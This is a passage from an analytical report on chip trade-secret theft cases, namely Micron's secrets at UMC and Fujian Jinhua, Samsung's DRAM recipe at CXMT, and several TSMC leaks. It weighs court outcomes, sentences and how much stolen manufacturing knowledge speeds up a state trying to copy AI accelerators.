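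Micron's figures could not show that UMC's machines would print the same gaps reliably, so UMC's engineers still had to run their own tests. The spreadsheet also lacked the order of the manufacturing steps, the machine settings and the memory chip's circuits. The travelers would have supplied the order and the settings, but UMC's plea did not cover those documents.

UMC argued that its technology was fundamentally different because its memory cell, the structure that stores one bit, had a 3x2 layout and Micron's had a 2x3 layout. The spreadsheet's file name refers to the "periphery", which in a memory chip usually means the surrounding circuits that select, read and write the cells. The difference in layout is a limited defence because two companies can use different cells and still benefit from the same distances in those circuits.

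UMC did not transfer its first-generation process to Jinhua until September 2018, 25 months after the draft appeared. In October 2016 Chen had told a recruiting fair in California that UMC had already transferred DRAM technology to Jinhua, but he was trying to attract staff and may have meant an early version. UMC says it made significant efforts to remove unauthorised information once its top management learned of it. If those efforts succeeded, the final process may have contained none of Micron's figures, though engineers who had seen the figures would still have known which distances worked.

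No one has published an estimate of how long UMC would have taken without the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet probably saved months at most, since design rules are only one part of a manufacturing process and the project still took more than two years.

### The Taiwanese courts

In June 2020 the Taichung District Court convicted UMC, Ho, Wang and Rong under Taiwan's Trade Secret Act. It found that the three men intended the secrets for use in mainland China, which raises the maximum prison sentence from five years to ten. In January 2022 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court found the evidence insufficient for this more serious offence and greatly reduced the penalties. The table combines the blog's summary, Erie's account and TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022).

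| Defendant | District court, June 2020 | Appeal, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Rong | 6 years 6 months in prison, NT$6 million fine | acquitted |
| Ho | 5 years 6 months, NT$5 million | 1 year, NT$1 million |
| Wang | 4 years 6 months, NT$4 million | 6 months and a fine |
| UMC | NT$100 million fine (about US$3.5 million) | NT$20 million fine |

UMC's reduced fine is final. Prosecutors appealed against the rulings on the three men, and in August 2022 Taiwan's Supreme Court sent their case back to the appeal court. The Supreme Court told the appeal judges to consider evidence including Ho's employment contract with Jinhua and a message in which Wang described doing the research in Taiwan and transferring the technology to the mainland.

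The returned case was still open in November 2024, when the appeal court, at UMC's request, restricted how Rong and his lawyers could inspect some of the evidence, including UMC's own DRAM design rules. The judges agreed that the rules were a trade secret and that UMC could lose its competitive advantage if they were disclosed, according to Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *智慧財產及商業法院刑事裁定* (2024). Design rules for an old generation of memory evidently still had some value eight years after the first draft.

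Taiwanese prosecutors did not charge Jinhua, but they asked the district court to make UMC give up $700 million, the same sum as Jinhua's two payments under the agreement. According to UMC, the court refused because it saw no evidence that UMC had used the trade secret or that Jinhua had received it. One of UMC's lawyers said the same in an interview for *The Latham Team That Whittled DOJ’s ‘China Initiative’ Case Against UMC Down* (Todd, 2020). It is unclear how this fits with the same court's conviction of Wang for giving UMC's engineers information that sped up their work. Perhaps the judges accepted that UMC had used the figures in a draft but saw no proof that its income from Jinhua depended on them.

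### The American prosecution

A grand jury in San Francisco indicted UMC, Jinhua, Chen, Ho and Wang in September 2018 on charges including conspiracy to commit economic espionage and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The US Department of Justice also filed a civil suit, *United States’ Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2018), to stop UMC, Jinhua and Chen from passing the secrets on and to keep DRAM made by either company out of the United States.

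In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, for receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. By pleading guilty to this charge, UMC did not admit that it had meant to benefit a foreign government. It agreed to pay $60 million, serve three years of probation and help prosecute Jinhua. In return the Justice Department dropped the other charges and its civil suit against UMC. UMC accepted legal responsibility but said its top management had not known what the employees were doing. Whether that is true depends on whether top management includes Chen, who was a senior vice president.

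Micron had filed its own suit in California in December 2017. UMC and Jinhua sued Micron in China the following month, and in July 2018 a court in Fuzhou temporarily barred two Micron subsidiaries from selling 26 memory products in the country, according to UMC (2018). Judge Maxine Chesney, who was also hearing the criminal case, put Micron's suit on hold in July 2019. UMC settled with Micron in November 2021 for an undisclosed payment, as Law360 reported.

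Jinhua and Micron settled in December 2023, seven months after the Chinese government barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure. Micron was trying to repair relations with Beijing at the time, so the settlement is poor evidence about whether Jinhua took anything.

By then Jinhua was the only defendant to face trial. Chen, Ho and Wang never appeared in the San Francisco court, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China. On 27 February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Chesney acquitted Jinhua of both conspiracies and of economic espionage. She announced her decision orally and did not explain it in the one-page written order, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024).

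The best available account of the judge's reasoning is a Bloomberg report, reprinted by Air Freight News as *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*. She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated the Micron data that had allegedly passed through UMC. The case therefore seems to have failed on whether Jinhua received the secrets or on whether it knew they were stolen, but without written reasons it is unclear which. Intent to benefit a foreign government was probably easier to prove, since Jinhua's main shareholders were state-owned enterprises.

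Prosecutors could show that UMC had Micron's trade secrets, and UMC helped them, but they could not prove that the secrets reached Jinhua. Chen's move from UMC to Jinhua made this plausible but did not show what he took with him.

The acquittal means prosecutors did not prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. It does not establish that the process Jinhua received was free of Micron's information. Jinhua was paying UMC for a finished process, so it could have benefited from Micron's secrets without ever holding a Micron file. A state preparing for breakout could gain from stolen secrets in the same way, by hiring a foreign company whose engineers quietly use them.

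### The valuation

Prosecutors said the eight secrets were worth between $400 million and $8.75 billion to UMC and Jinhua. According to the indictment, that value included the research, design and other reproduction costs that the two companies had avoided. The indictment gives no calculation for either figure.

The wording closely follows the law on fines, under which a company convicted of economic espionage can be fined up to three times the value of the secret to it, including those avoided costs. Three times the higher figure is about $26 billion. That is consistent with the US Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018), which says each company faced a fine of more than $20 billion.

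The lower figure may come from the fee that Jinhua had promised UMC, which was the same amount. The higher figure is about 55% more than all the money the Chinese state had put into Jinhua, so Jinhua could not have spent that much on research. It may instead reflect what Micron had spent over several generations of memory.

UMC's $60 million fine doesn't measure the value of the stolen technology, because UMC agreed to it in a plea deal over a single file. Time matters more than cost for breakout, and avoided costs are a poor measure of time saved. A company can sometimes spend more to finish sooner, but it still has to wait for each batch of test wafers.

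### What stopped the factory

In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on its Entity List, which blocked the company from buying American chip-making equipment, components and software. Jinhua's roughly $6 billion plant in Jinjiang was then within months of full-scale production, according to Bloomberg. American and European suppliers and engineers left the city.

Jinhua had relied heavily on American equipment makers. Two years earlier, Chen and Chinese government officials had visited three of them, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor, to get help with production.

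Erie writes that Jinhua had to stop making memory chips within a few months. It resumed operations only in 2022, when Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, helped it switch to logic chips, which process data instead of storing it. In August 2023 the leading association of global chip companies warned that Huawei was assembling a network of secret chip factories, and named Jinhua as part of it.

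Jinhua evidently lacked tools and support, not designs, and the timing supports this inference. UMC had transferred its first-generation process in September, and the American restrictions could not reverse that transfer. Jinhua also kept its building and its state owners. In October it lost access to new machines and to the people who installed and adjusted them.

"Within months of full-scale production" describes a schedule, which the plant might have missed. A process that works in one factory usually needs a lot of tuning in another, and Jinhua had received this one only a month earlier. No published figures show how many working chips its early production yielded. The Soviet plated-wire plant also had full manufacturing documents, but it fell far short of its rated output. Jinhua blamed the restrictions for wrecking its production plans, but as a defendant it had an interest in saying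 so.

The restart in 2022 is ambiguous too. Jinhua evidently had enough working equipment by then to make some kind of chip, but it might still have lacked particular machines for DRAM, or its DRAM process might not have been worth reviving. The simplest explanation is that Huawei, which the United States had put on the same list in 2019, needed logic chips and could choose what Jinhua made.

On balance, the loss of suppliers still best explains the 2018 halt. That doesn't show the process information was unimportant, because Jinhua already had a process when the restrictions came. Without UMC's process, the factory would have had nothing to make.

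The case seems to have ended too early to show what Micron's files were worth. Jinhua never produced enough for anyone to compare its costs or its share of working chips with Micron's. UMC's project began with an older generation of memory, so it made little use of the most advanced documents. The travelers for Micron's 20-nanometre and "1x" chips would have been more useful later, when UMC or Jinhua tried to catch up. A factory that kept its suppliers would be a better test, and the case over Samsung's DRAM process and the Chinese company CXMT is closer to that situation.

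A state considering breakout would still have good reason to worry about its suppliers first. Jinhua's factory stood idle for roughly three years, probably far longer than a spreadsheet of design rules had saved. Other members of a chip agreement would presumably withdraw equipment and engineers as soon as they discovered a breach. Unless the state had its own tools, or a large stock of spare parts and people who could maintain foreign ones, it might have no working factory in which to make chips from a stolen accelerator design.

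## Samsung's DRAM process and CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) started in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016, the year UMC agreed to work for Fujian Jinhua. Neither CXMT nor Jinhua had made DRAM before, but only CXMT reached mass production. By the last quarter of 2025 it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 7.67% of the market, according to Liao's *CXMT IPO*. South Korean courts have convicted two former Samsung employees of helping to move Samsung's manufacturing process to CXMT. The secrets were mostly about manufacturing, with a few about equipment. The case is a fairly good test of how much a stolen process recipe helps a company that can use it.

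### The prosecutors' account

CXMT began recruiting from Samsung around the time the company started. It offered engineers at least twice their old salary after tax, and promised some up to 3 billion won (about $2 million), according to *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), which relays reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. Some recruits joined a fertiliser company on paper, or travelled to Hefei through another city. CXMT told staff to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby, and to send four heart symbols by phone if the authorities arrested them.

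The case centres on an engineer named Park, who had worked on Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process. Prosecutors say that in September 2016, before he left Samsung, he copied about 600 process steps by hand because he thought the company would notice copied files or photographs. *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) reports that he used a Samsung-issued notebook and that prosecutors later identified him by his handwriting. Park allegedly gave the notes to CXMT's head of development. He is now in China and wanted by Interpol, so no court has tried him.

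Prosecutors also say CXMT technicians obtained manufacturing information from SK Hynix, South Korea's other large memory company, through a subcontractor in June 2020. If so, CXMT still wanted outside help almost four years after it received Samsung's recipe.

On 23 December 2025 prosecutors announced that they had indicted ten people, five of them in custody, Yang reported for Reuters. The ten included Jeon, a former Samsung employee, and three members of CXMT's second development team, whom prosecutors had charged in October.

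### What the courts have decided

Two men have received seven-year sentences, and higher courts later shortened both. The first was Kim, a former Samsung department head who led CXMT's first development team. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced him to seven years and fined him 200 million won (about $139,000), according to DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*. An appeal court cut the sentence to six years, partly because it found that he had not directly taken part in leaking some of Samsung's core technology. The Supreme Court then sent the case back. It held that acquiring, using and disclosing a trade secret are separate offences, according to Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. In April 2026 the retrial court sentenced him to six years and four months.

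A co-defendant named Bang, who had worked for a Samsung partner company, helped Kim give CXMT secret technical data that belonged to a supplier of chip-making machines, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*.

In April 2026 the court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison, finding that he had conspired in the leak and had used Samsung's technology knowing where it came from. On 22 October the Seoul High Court reduced the sentence to five years because Jeon had only gathered information on equipment spending and was helping as a witness in other CXMT cases, according to *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026). Both sides then had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

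| Claim | Standing after the October 2026 ruling |
|---|---|
| Samsung's 18-nanometre process information reached CXMT, where people used it | Courts found this when they convicted Kim and Jeon |
| CXMT received technical data from an equipment supplier | Courts found this when they convicted Kim and Bang |
| Park copied about 600 steps by hand | Prosecutors allege it; Park has not stood trial |
| CXMT's leaders planned the theft from the start | Jeon testified to it |
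| SK Hynix's information reached CXMT in 2020 | Prosecutors allege it |
| The theft made mass production in 2023 possible | Prosecutors allege it |

Jeon gave the most damaging evidence about CXMT itself. In August 2026 he testified that its chief executive and chief technology officer had planned from the beginning to take Samsung's recipe. He said CXMT started with no research facilities and "no intention of developing technology through its own research" (translated in Tom's Hardware, *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*). In September he added that he had been completely certain CXMT's recipe was Samsung's.

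Jeon's testimony calls for some caution. He denied everything at his first trial, changed his account on appeal and got a shorter sentence partly for cooperating. He also told the appeal court he knew nothing about the 18-nanometre process, because his experience at Samsung had stopped at 40 nanometres. He inferred the recipe's origin from the way CXMT bought machines. At a hearing on 1 October he said he had only suspected a leak.

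CXMT declined to comment on the December indictments and did not immediately respond to Yang after Jeon's conviction. The reported defendants are all individuals, so CXMT has not had to answer the accusations in these trials. It may have to answer them if Samsung takes the testimony to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports. Legal experts think this is possible, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*.

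Most of the other defendants say they knew of no theft, and that the former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories.

### Why a recipe needs adapting

Samsung's Process Recipe Plan names the machine for each manufacturing step and gives details such as gas flow ratios, the pressure inside the machine and settings for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*.

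Park can't have copied all of that in full. His notes reportedly filled 12 pages, or about 50 steps a page, roughly one line each. Micron's equivalent document for its 25-nanometre process ran to 233 pages. One line has room for the name of the step, the machine and a few important settings. CXMT may have had more than the notes, though. Investigators searching a server found a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's recipe, and Park later complained to Jeon about a paper printout.

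Even a complete copy of Samsung's process would have needed a lot of adjustment. The same settings can give different results on a different model of machine, or on the same model with a worn part. For example, if gas spreads less evenly across the wafer, a step that should etch every hole to the same depth leaves some too shallow. Engineers have to run test wafers, measure them and change the settings until the result is right, then check that the changes haven't caused problems in a later step. Prosecutors say CXMT adjusted the stolen data to its own equipment and validated the result.

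A DRAM process also leaves very little room for error, because each chip has to survive every step. CXMT's recipe had 615 steps. If each step independently spoiled one chip in 100, only about one chip in 500 would work. If each spoiled one in 1,000, about 54% would work. Real defects are not independent, and DRAM makers can repair some of them with spare cells. But the calculation shows why a factory can have the right steps in the right order and still make almost no chips it can sell.

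Diep Anh reports that CXMT's materials matched Samsung's by 98.2%. It is unclear what the comparison counted. If it counted steps, only about 11 of the 615 differed. If it included machine settings, such a close match would be surprising, since CXMT had to change those. The figure more likely reflects which steps CXMT used and their order, which fits Jeon's recollection that the order hardly changed once the recipe was complete.

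CXMT's accounts suggest that making the chips well took much longer than obtaining the recipe. According to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), the company's gross margin was -113% in 2023, so its products cost more than twice what customers paid for them. The margin was still slightly negative in 2024. Low yield was probably only one reason, since a new factory is expensive and memory prices vary widely. But in early 2026 each bit of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, still cost CXMT over 30% more to make than it cost the three leading companies. A state in breakout could ignore the financial losses, but spoiled wafers would still reduce the number of chips it got from each machine.

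### Seven years against Samsung's five

Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) on research for its DRAM process before it began mass production in February 2016, according to *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China* (Shaik, 2025). Press reports call the process "18-nanometre" or "10-nanometre-class", and the second label covers anything between 10 and 20 nanometres.

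CXMT expected to be much faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, leaked court documents describe a plan called Project Hefei, which prosecutors say CXMT's head of development led.

| Stage | Samsung | CXMT's alleged plan | What CXMT reportedly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work | about 2011 | August 2016 | 2016 |
| Samsung's recipe in hand | does not apply | September 2016 | September 2016 or soon after |
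| Research finished | by February 2016 | July 2017 | unknown |
| Large equipment order | unknown | unknown | 2018 |
| Volume production | February 2016 | August 2018, at 10,000 wafers a month | 2023 |

CXMT took about seven years to do what Samsung had done in five, and missed its own target by about five years. By that comparison alone, the stolen recipe appears to have saved no time.

Samsung is a poor comparison for a beginner, however. It had made DRAM for decades, and its engineers started the 18-nanometre process with working factories and an earlier generation to improve on. CXMT had to build a factory, hire people to run it and learn to make DRAM. A better comparison would be a CXMT that never saw Samsung's recipe, but no such company exists. Without the recipe, CXMT might have needed ten years, or it might have run out of patience or money and never made the chip. In that last case,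 the recipe would have made the difference between success and failure, and counting the years saved would make little sense.

In 2018 CXMT spent 1.5 trillion won on what the industry calls a one-pass investment, ordering all the machines for its planned output at once. A more careful company would first prove its process on a small line. Jeon argued that nobody would place such an order without a recipe that was certain to work. He may be overstating this, because a company with generous state backing can take that risk. If he is right, the recipe saved CXMT time by reducing the research it had to do and by letting it buy machines before it had finished testing.

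CXMT therefore took about two years to reach a recipe it would commit a factory to, and about five more to reach mass production. The second stage alone took as long as Samsung's whole programme. If CXMT would otherwise have needed Samsung's five years to develop a recipe, the theft saved roughly three years. The true saving could be higher, since a beginner would probably have been slower than Samsung, or lower, since CXMT had other sources of knowledge.

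The only published figure is weak. The Tom's Hardware article on the handwritten notes puts CXMT's mass production two years earlier than expected, without giving the expected date or its source. It also dates that production to 2024 in one place and 2023 in another.

### Engineers, Qimonda, money and machines

The other defendants' account of pooling their memories is somewhat plausible. According to a Korean newspaper report cited by TrendForce, 35% of CXMT's engineers were South Korean, and people who had run a process for years would remember much of it.

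One piece of evidence from the trials seems to distinguish what engineers remembered from what they took from notes. CXMT's first 18-nanometre recipe had 536 steps, and Jeon considered it poor. It grew to 615 steps after CXMT hired a specialist in ion implantation, in which a machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. The specialist was probably Park, since 채 also credits his arrival with the quick completion of the 615 steps. Jeon said at his first trial that engineers could rebuild such a recipe from memory, but on appeal he said this was impossible.

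Comparing CXMT's recipe before and after Park's involvement is an imperfect test of how much his notes helped. He also brought his own expertise, which alone might account for some of the 79 extra steps. CXMT drew up its plan in August 2016, only a month before Park copied the steps, so the first recipe was an early draft that would have improved anyway. The courts' findings make it very likely that CXMT used Samsung's information, but they don't show how far its engineers would have got without it.

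CXMT also had a lawful source of technology. Qimonda, a German DRAM company, went bankrupt in 2009, and in December 2019 CXMT licensed a large set of its patents from their new owner. CXMT's leaders have said they also obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. Wang and colleagues treat Qimonda's technology as the foundation of CXMT's business.

Qimonda's main contribution was the buried wordline. A DRAM cell stores one bit in a capacitor, and a transistor connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip. The wordline is the wire that switches on a row of these transistors. Qimonda placed it in a trench in the silicon, which cut cell area by a quarter and reduced the leakage that makes cells lose their data. The three leading companies now also use buried wordlines, so some of the resemblance between CXMT's process and Samsung's might have arisen without theft.

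Qimonda's documents could not have contained an 18-nanometre recipe, because its cell belonged to the 46-nanometre class, several generations earlier. CXMT probably learned what to build from those documents and how to build a much smaller version from Samsung's recipe. It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years in senior development jobs at Qimonda and its parent companies. Wang and colleagues argue that he supplied knowledge the documents lacked, such as which design choices to keep and how to move a laboratory cell into volume production.

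State money mattered at least as much as the recipe. Hefei's investment funds paid for 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan in the first phase of the project. CXMT made its first annual profit only in 2025, when it still had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan (over $5 billion). Few private investors would have waited that long. Without the state's money, the recipe would have been of little use, because CXMT could not have kept its factory running while its engineers learned to apply the recipe.

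CXMT also needed machines, and in 2018 a DRAM factory depended heavily on American, Japanese and Dutch equipment. The company placed its big equipment order in the same year that Jinhua lost its American suppliers. Access to equipment is the clearest difference between the two companies, though two cases are too few to prove that it was decisive.

### What this means for copying an accelerator

CXMT's success is weak evidence that a state could copy a logic chip from its layout, because CXMT's engineers had a different problem. Most of a DRAM chip is one small cell repeated billions of times, and making billions of cells work is harder than drawing one. An accelerator has far less repetition, and its value lies largely in the arrangement of its circuits and the software written for it. Park's notes described how to make Samsung's memory and contained no drawing of a chip. Chen and Hsiao report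 in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* that CXMT's second development team also reverse-engineered Samsung's designs, but give no details.

Hiring engineers also helps less with a stolen layout than with a stolen recipe, because a factory engineer who remembers an etching step can fill a gap in the recipe, but nobody remembers the connections between billions of transistors.

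CXMT could also catch mistakes sooner than a team adapting a stolen layout can. It could measure a test wafer after a single step and correct the settings before going on. The team with the stolen layout can simulate its work, but some faults appear only when finished chips come back from the factory, months after tape-out.

Finally, software is a much smaller problem for a DRAM maker than for a company copying an AI accelerator. Memory chips follow published standards, so a DDR5 chip from CXMT can work in a computer designed for Samsung's. A copied accelerator still needs all of its software, which the chip layout doesn't include.

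The case is more relevant to high-bandwidth memory, which an accelerator needs. Prosecutors say the stolen process also helped prepare CXMT to make it. By the end of 2025, nine years after Park allegedly copied his notes, CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for this memory, Wang and colleagues estimate. They expect about 30,000 by the end of 2026. Some of the delay was commercial, because ordinary DRAM had become extremely profitable. A state breaking out of the treaty could order its memory company to switch sooner.

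## Leaks from TSMC

The best-documented leaks from TSMC all concern manufacturing. None is known to include the layout of a customer's accelerator, and the notes that Park allegedly copied at Samsung contained no chip layout either. A thief inside TSMC could in principle take both manufacturing secrets and chip layouts, because the company holds the finished layouts of the chips it makes for Nvidia, Apple and many others.

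### SMIC's early processes

Richard Chang, who had run a Taiwanese foundry that TSMC bought in 2000, founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in Shanghai that year. SMIC, now China's largest foundry, hired more than 100 people from TSMC. In December 2003 TSMC sued SMIC in a federal court in California for patent infringement and trade-secret theft. TSMC alleged that SMIC had asked some recruits to bring TSMC's process documents and had used the documents to develop its own manufacturing processes.

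SMIC settled in January 2005 for $175 million, to be paid over six years. The two companies licensed each other's patents, but TSMC did not license its trade secrets, and the settlement did not resolve whether SMIC had stolen any. In August 2006 TSMC sued again in a California state court, alleging that SMIC had broken the agreement and was still using its secrets. A jury agreed in November 2009. The companies settled within days, before the jury could consider damages. SMIC promised another $200 million, plus shares and warrants totaling about 10% of the company, and Chang resigned. The jury's finding is much better evidence of copying than either settlement, although a civil case requires less proof than a criminal one.

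SMIC began pilot production in 2001, about a year after breaking ground, and by 2002 it was making 0.18-micrometre chips, roughly three years after TSMC. The gap narrowed to about two years at the 90-nanometre generation, then widened. SMIC reached 28-nanometre production in 2015 and 14-nanometre in 2019, each about four years after TSMC's nearest equivalent.

TSMC's documents may have given SMIC a fast start that did not carry over to later process generations. But SMIC also had experienced engineers, foreign equipment and a 0.18-micrometre process licensed from Chartered, a foundry in Singapore, and later processes were harder for everyone. It is therefore impossible to say how much of SMIC's early speed came from the documents, and nobody has published a credible estimate.

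In a recent prosecution over data on a 0.13-micrometre process, TSMC argued that a competitor could use the data to copy TSMC's successes and greatly shorten its own learning curve. The argument appears in *刑事裁定 115年度刑營秘聲字第7號*, an order of Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court. TSMC gave no figure for the time saved, and it had a reason to stress the data's value because it was asking the court to keep the data secret.

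Hiring experienced people can have a similar effect, even if they bring no documents. SMIC reached 14 nanometres two years after appointing Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, as joint chief executive. TSMC had earlier persuaded a Taiwanese court to bar him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, on the grounds that he could not avoid disclosing what he knew. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章忠信, 2026), a law journal article, notes that TSMC expected his knowledge to stay valuable until the end of 2020, although he had left the company in 2009.

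### The 2-nanometre case

In TSMC's best-known recent leak, the secrets went to one of its suppliers, Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes machines for coating, etching and cleaning silicon wafers. Etching machines remove material from the parts of a wafer that the printed pattern leaves exposed. Suppliers compete to have TSMC use their machines in as many steps of each new process as possible.

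Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC, responsible for raising the share of chips that work, before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From August 2023 he asked former colleagues for confidential material on TSMC's 2-nanometre process and photographed what they showed him. According to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026), he wanted information on how etching machines performed. *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (香港中通社, 2026) reports that the files also included experimental results.

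Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron used the material to review and improve its etching machines so that it could win a place in TSMC's 2-nanometre production, according to the Taipei Times. The stolen information was therefore about manufacturing. It would be valuable to a supplier, whose engineers could work first on the faults found in the customer's own tests. No published account says whether Tokyo Electron changed a particular machine because of the files, or how much time they saved.

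The theft was strange because the victim, TSMC, was also the customer that the thief hoped to please. Some industry veterans saw no clear reason for Tokyo Electron to take such a risk, according to Mochizuki and Wu (2025), in *TSMC secrets leak puts Japan’s Tokyo Electron on hot seat*. The company already sees its customers' ten-year technology plans so that it can develop suitable machines. The judge concluded that Chen had mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work, according to Lai and Chan (2026), in *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*. Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor the company's own inquiry had found that it organised the theft.

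Reports give different numbers of defendants because the case grew. Investigators first arrested six people. Prosecutors charged three in August 2025, added the Taiwanese subsidiary in December, and charged two more people in January 2026. They dropped the case against another TSMC employee, surnamed Liao, who had not intended the secrets for use abroad and against whom TSMC made no complaint. The court convicted five people and the subsidiary in April 2026. The table combines Bruyas's account with the penalties prosecutors requested, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *3 TSMC employees indicted on trade secret theft charges* (2025), 章's article, and Hsieh and Wu's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026).

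| Defendant | Role | Prosecutors sought | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | collected the secrets | 14 years, then 7 more in the second indictment | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | 8 years 8 months | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 7 years | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan executive who deleted evidence | 1 year | 10 months, suspended |
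| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | NT$145 million in fines | NT$150 million fine (about US$4.8 million), suspended |

Wu and Ko got shorter terms because they had confessed and TSMC had forgiven them in writing. The company's fine is suspended on condition that it pays NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury, so it still has to pay the full amount. On 30 July 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, which made their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Wu and Ko had not appealed.

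Reports also disagree about what Chen Wei-chieh took. Hsieh and Wu describe it as 14-nanometre technology, which would be several generations old. The court, as quoted in Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft*, referred to the 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, the generation after 2 nanometres. The confusion probably arose because the legal category covers manufacturing technology for processes below 14 nanometres.

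A leak from a foundry can reveal a process years before reverse engineering could. Chen Wei-chieh copied files about TSMC's 14-angstrom process in 2024 and 2025, but TSMC does not plan to introduce the process until 2028, so nobody could yet buy a chip made with it and take it apart.

The leaked information would give a state in breakout a performance target, but not a chip design it could manufacture. If its equipment makers were behind, TSMC's test results could show them how well an etching machine has to perform. Mochizuki and Wu report that roughly 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales come from China, so improvements to its machines could in principle help Chinese factories too. There is no evidence that they did. TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and its Taiwanese subsidiary.

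### The CSMAC indictment

In July 2026 prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager, Chen Chih-chien, with copying 21 confidential documents. It was Taiwan's first case over an alleged attempt to take a core technology to China. The documents concerned manufacturing processes and materials, according to Liu in *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft*. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that only some of them cover core technologies.

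Prosecutors say that between May 2023 and February 2024 he and Ding Xiaohu, a Chinese national with a Hong Kong passport, planned a company in China. They meant to call it the China Semiconductor Materials Analysis Company, or CSMAC, and staff it with experienced Taiwanese engineers. Materials analysis companies examine the materials and structures inside chips, mainly to help factories find out why chips fail, but similar techniques can help reverse-engineer a competitor's product.

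Chen allegedly copied the documents to show Chinese investors and technical experts how much he knew, which would mean he used them more to prove his expertise than to guide production. He also allegedly took them home to study and meant to use the information in China. The plan to recruit engineers would probably have been worth more to China than the documents, since 21 documents could cover only a small part of what TSMC knows.

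Prosecutors say TSMC noticed irregularities and recovered every copy of the documents before anyone could use them in China, but TSMC could not recover what the former manager remembered. TechSoda's *Ex-TSMC Manager Indicted for Stealing 21 Trade Secrets for China* says the documents never left the company, but it also reports that he took them home.

Chen's DIGITIMES article, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (2026), says that prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees. This is almost certainly a mistake, since CNA's *台積電副理涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 檢方起訴求刑7年* (2026), Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026), Liu and James all report one defendant. Chen may have confused this case with the Tokyo Electron case, in which the court sent four engineers to prison. Ding would have been a second suspect,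 but he died in detention while facing separate spying charges, and prosecutors closed his part of the case.

Prosecutors have asked for seven years in prison. On 22 July a judge ordered Chen Chih-chien kept in custody for three months, according to CNA's *涉取得關鍵技術意圖外流中國 台積電前副理續羈押* (2026). No verdict has been reported, so the account of CSMAC is still an accusation.

### Taiwan's core-technology law

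Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act had no criminal penalties until 2013. In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act to give extra protection to what it calls national core key technologies. A review committee settled the first list of these technologies in November 2023, and the cabinet published it on 5 December. Item 19 covers the manufacture of chips below 14 nanometres, together with the key gases, chemicals and equipment.

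As 章 explains, Taiwanese law now distinguishes four offences, from least to most serious:

- stealing an ordinary trade secret, which prosecutors can pursue only if the owner complains;
- stealing one for use in a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau;
- stealing a core-technology secret for use in any of those places;
- stealing a core-technology secret for a foreign state, a hostile force or a body that either controls, which is economic espionage.

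The Tokyo Electron engineers fell under the third offence because the secrets were for a Japanese company. Prosecutors did not have to show that any government would benefit, so a core-technology conviction is easier to obtain than a US conviction for economic espionage, but it is also weaker evidence that a state was involved. A company can be fined for its employees' crimes unless its representative did everything possible to prevent them. According to prosecutors, Tokyo Electron Taiwan had only general rules and warnings.

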